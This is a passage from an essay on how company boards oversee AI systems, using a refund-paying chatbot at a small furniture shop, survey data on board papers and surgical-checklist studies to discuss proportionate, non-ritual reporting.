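A company with nine employees has no internal auditors and may have no committees. The UK Institute of Directors suggests that small firms share or outsource the review of their AI systems. Singapore's practice of matching controls to risk is more helpful, because it frees many small firms from most of the work. The Straits Times explains that basic policies are enough under this approach when poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, for example if staff use AI to proofread emails or design marketing material. A basic policy might forbid staff to enter clients' confidential information into AI tools.

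An AI system that spends money needs more than that. Suppose a furniture shop has three directors, two of whom run it, and a chatbot that refunds customers up to £50. The third director could ask five questions each month:

1. What did the chatbot do?
2. Where do the figures come from, and up to what date?
3. What do they leave out?
4. Who compared them with something the chatbot cannot change?
5. Could it do anything that we could not undo?

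For the fourth, the director could choose 20 refunds from the bank statement and ask to see the customers' messages. If the chatbot pays 60 refunds a month, this would check a third of them and take perhaps an hour. The shop should also ask its payment provider to cap refunds at, say, £300 a day, so that a fault over a weekend costs at most £600. If all the directors work in the business, their outside accountant could do the check.

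### Whether such practices improve decisions

Pantelides has survey evidence that structure helps, at least with the quality of board papers.

| Practice | Measure | With the practice | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear, structured brief for authors | Directors who rate their packs "good" or "excellent" | 49% | 14% |
| Templates for papers | Organisations that rate their packs "weak" or "poor" | 50% | 84% |
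| Structured feedback to authors | Organisations that rate their packs "weak" or "poor" | 48% | 81% |

The differences are large, but the practices may not have caused them. An organisation that briefs its authors carefully probably also has a good company secretary and a chief executive who takes the board seriously. The respondents rated their own packs, and Board Intelligence, which helped to produce the guidance, sells software for preparing packs. A director may also make a poor decision using a paper they like.

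There is better evidence about checklists from surgery, though the setting is very different. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item safety checklist, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues found a much smaller drop across 101 hospitals in Ontario, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been due to chance, even though the hospitals reported using a checklist in nearly all operations.

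Both studies compared periods before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so other improvements could have affected either result. The Ontario hospitals also had less room to improve. But one plausible reason for the difference is that the first eight hospitals had chosen to take part and trained their teams, while those in Ontario had to report publicly how often they used the checklist. If so, a board that only counts completed statements should expect little benefit from them.

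### When the form becomes a ritual

Pantelides describes executive summaries in which the author fills in a template with the paper's title, its sponsor and the committees that have seen it, but tells the board nothing useful. The specimen statement could become just as uninformative, with "known gaps: none" copied from one month to the next.

Internal audit's surprise checks are the main protection against managers copying last month's entries, because a manager who does so risks having to explain it to the committee. The company secretary could also track how often each line leads to a question or changes a decision. If the line on definitions has done neither in two years, and an audit finds that its entries were accurate, the board could drop it from routine reports. The line on irreversible actions should stay even if it is nearly always empty, because catching one such action would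 justify keeping it.

An honest statement also has a drawback for directors, because they can no longer say, as Star Entertainment's did, that nothing had alerted them. Avoiding the question for that reason, as a cautious lawyer might advise, would be bad for the company, whose customers go on complaining whether or not the directors hear about it. It would also be risky for the directors under Delaware's duty of oversight.

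### When the board starts to manage

Directors can also ask for too much. In Pantelides' research, 60% of organisations already find that their board papers focus too much on operations at the expense of strategy, and adding a page about classifiers and call recordings could make this worse.

One way to separate the board's role from management's is to ask what directors would do with a piece of information. It should go to the board if it could lead directors to change a limit, refuse an approval, order an audit or replace an executive, and to management if it could only help someone adjust the classifier. The insurer's directors need to know that the classifier misses 40% of complaints, because that affects whether they can trust the complaint rate. They don't need to choose the replacement, and choosing it would make it harder for them to judge the choice impartially when next year's figures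 came in.
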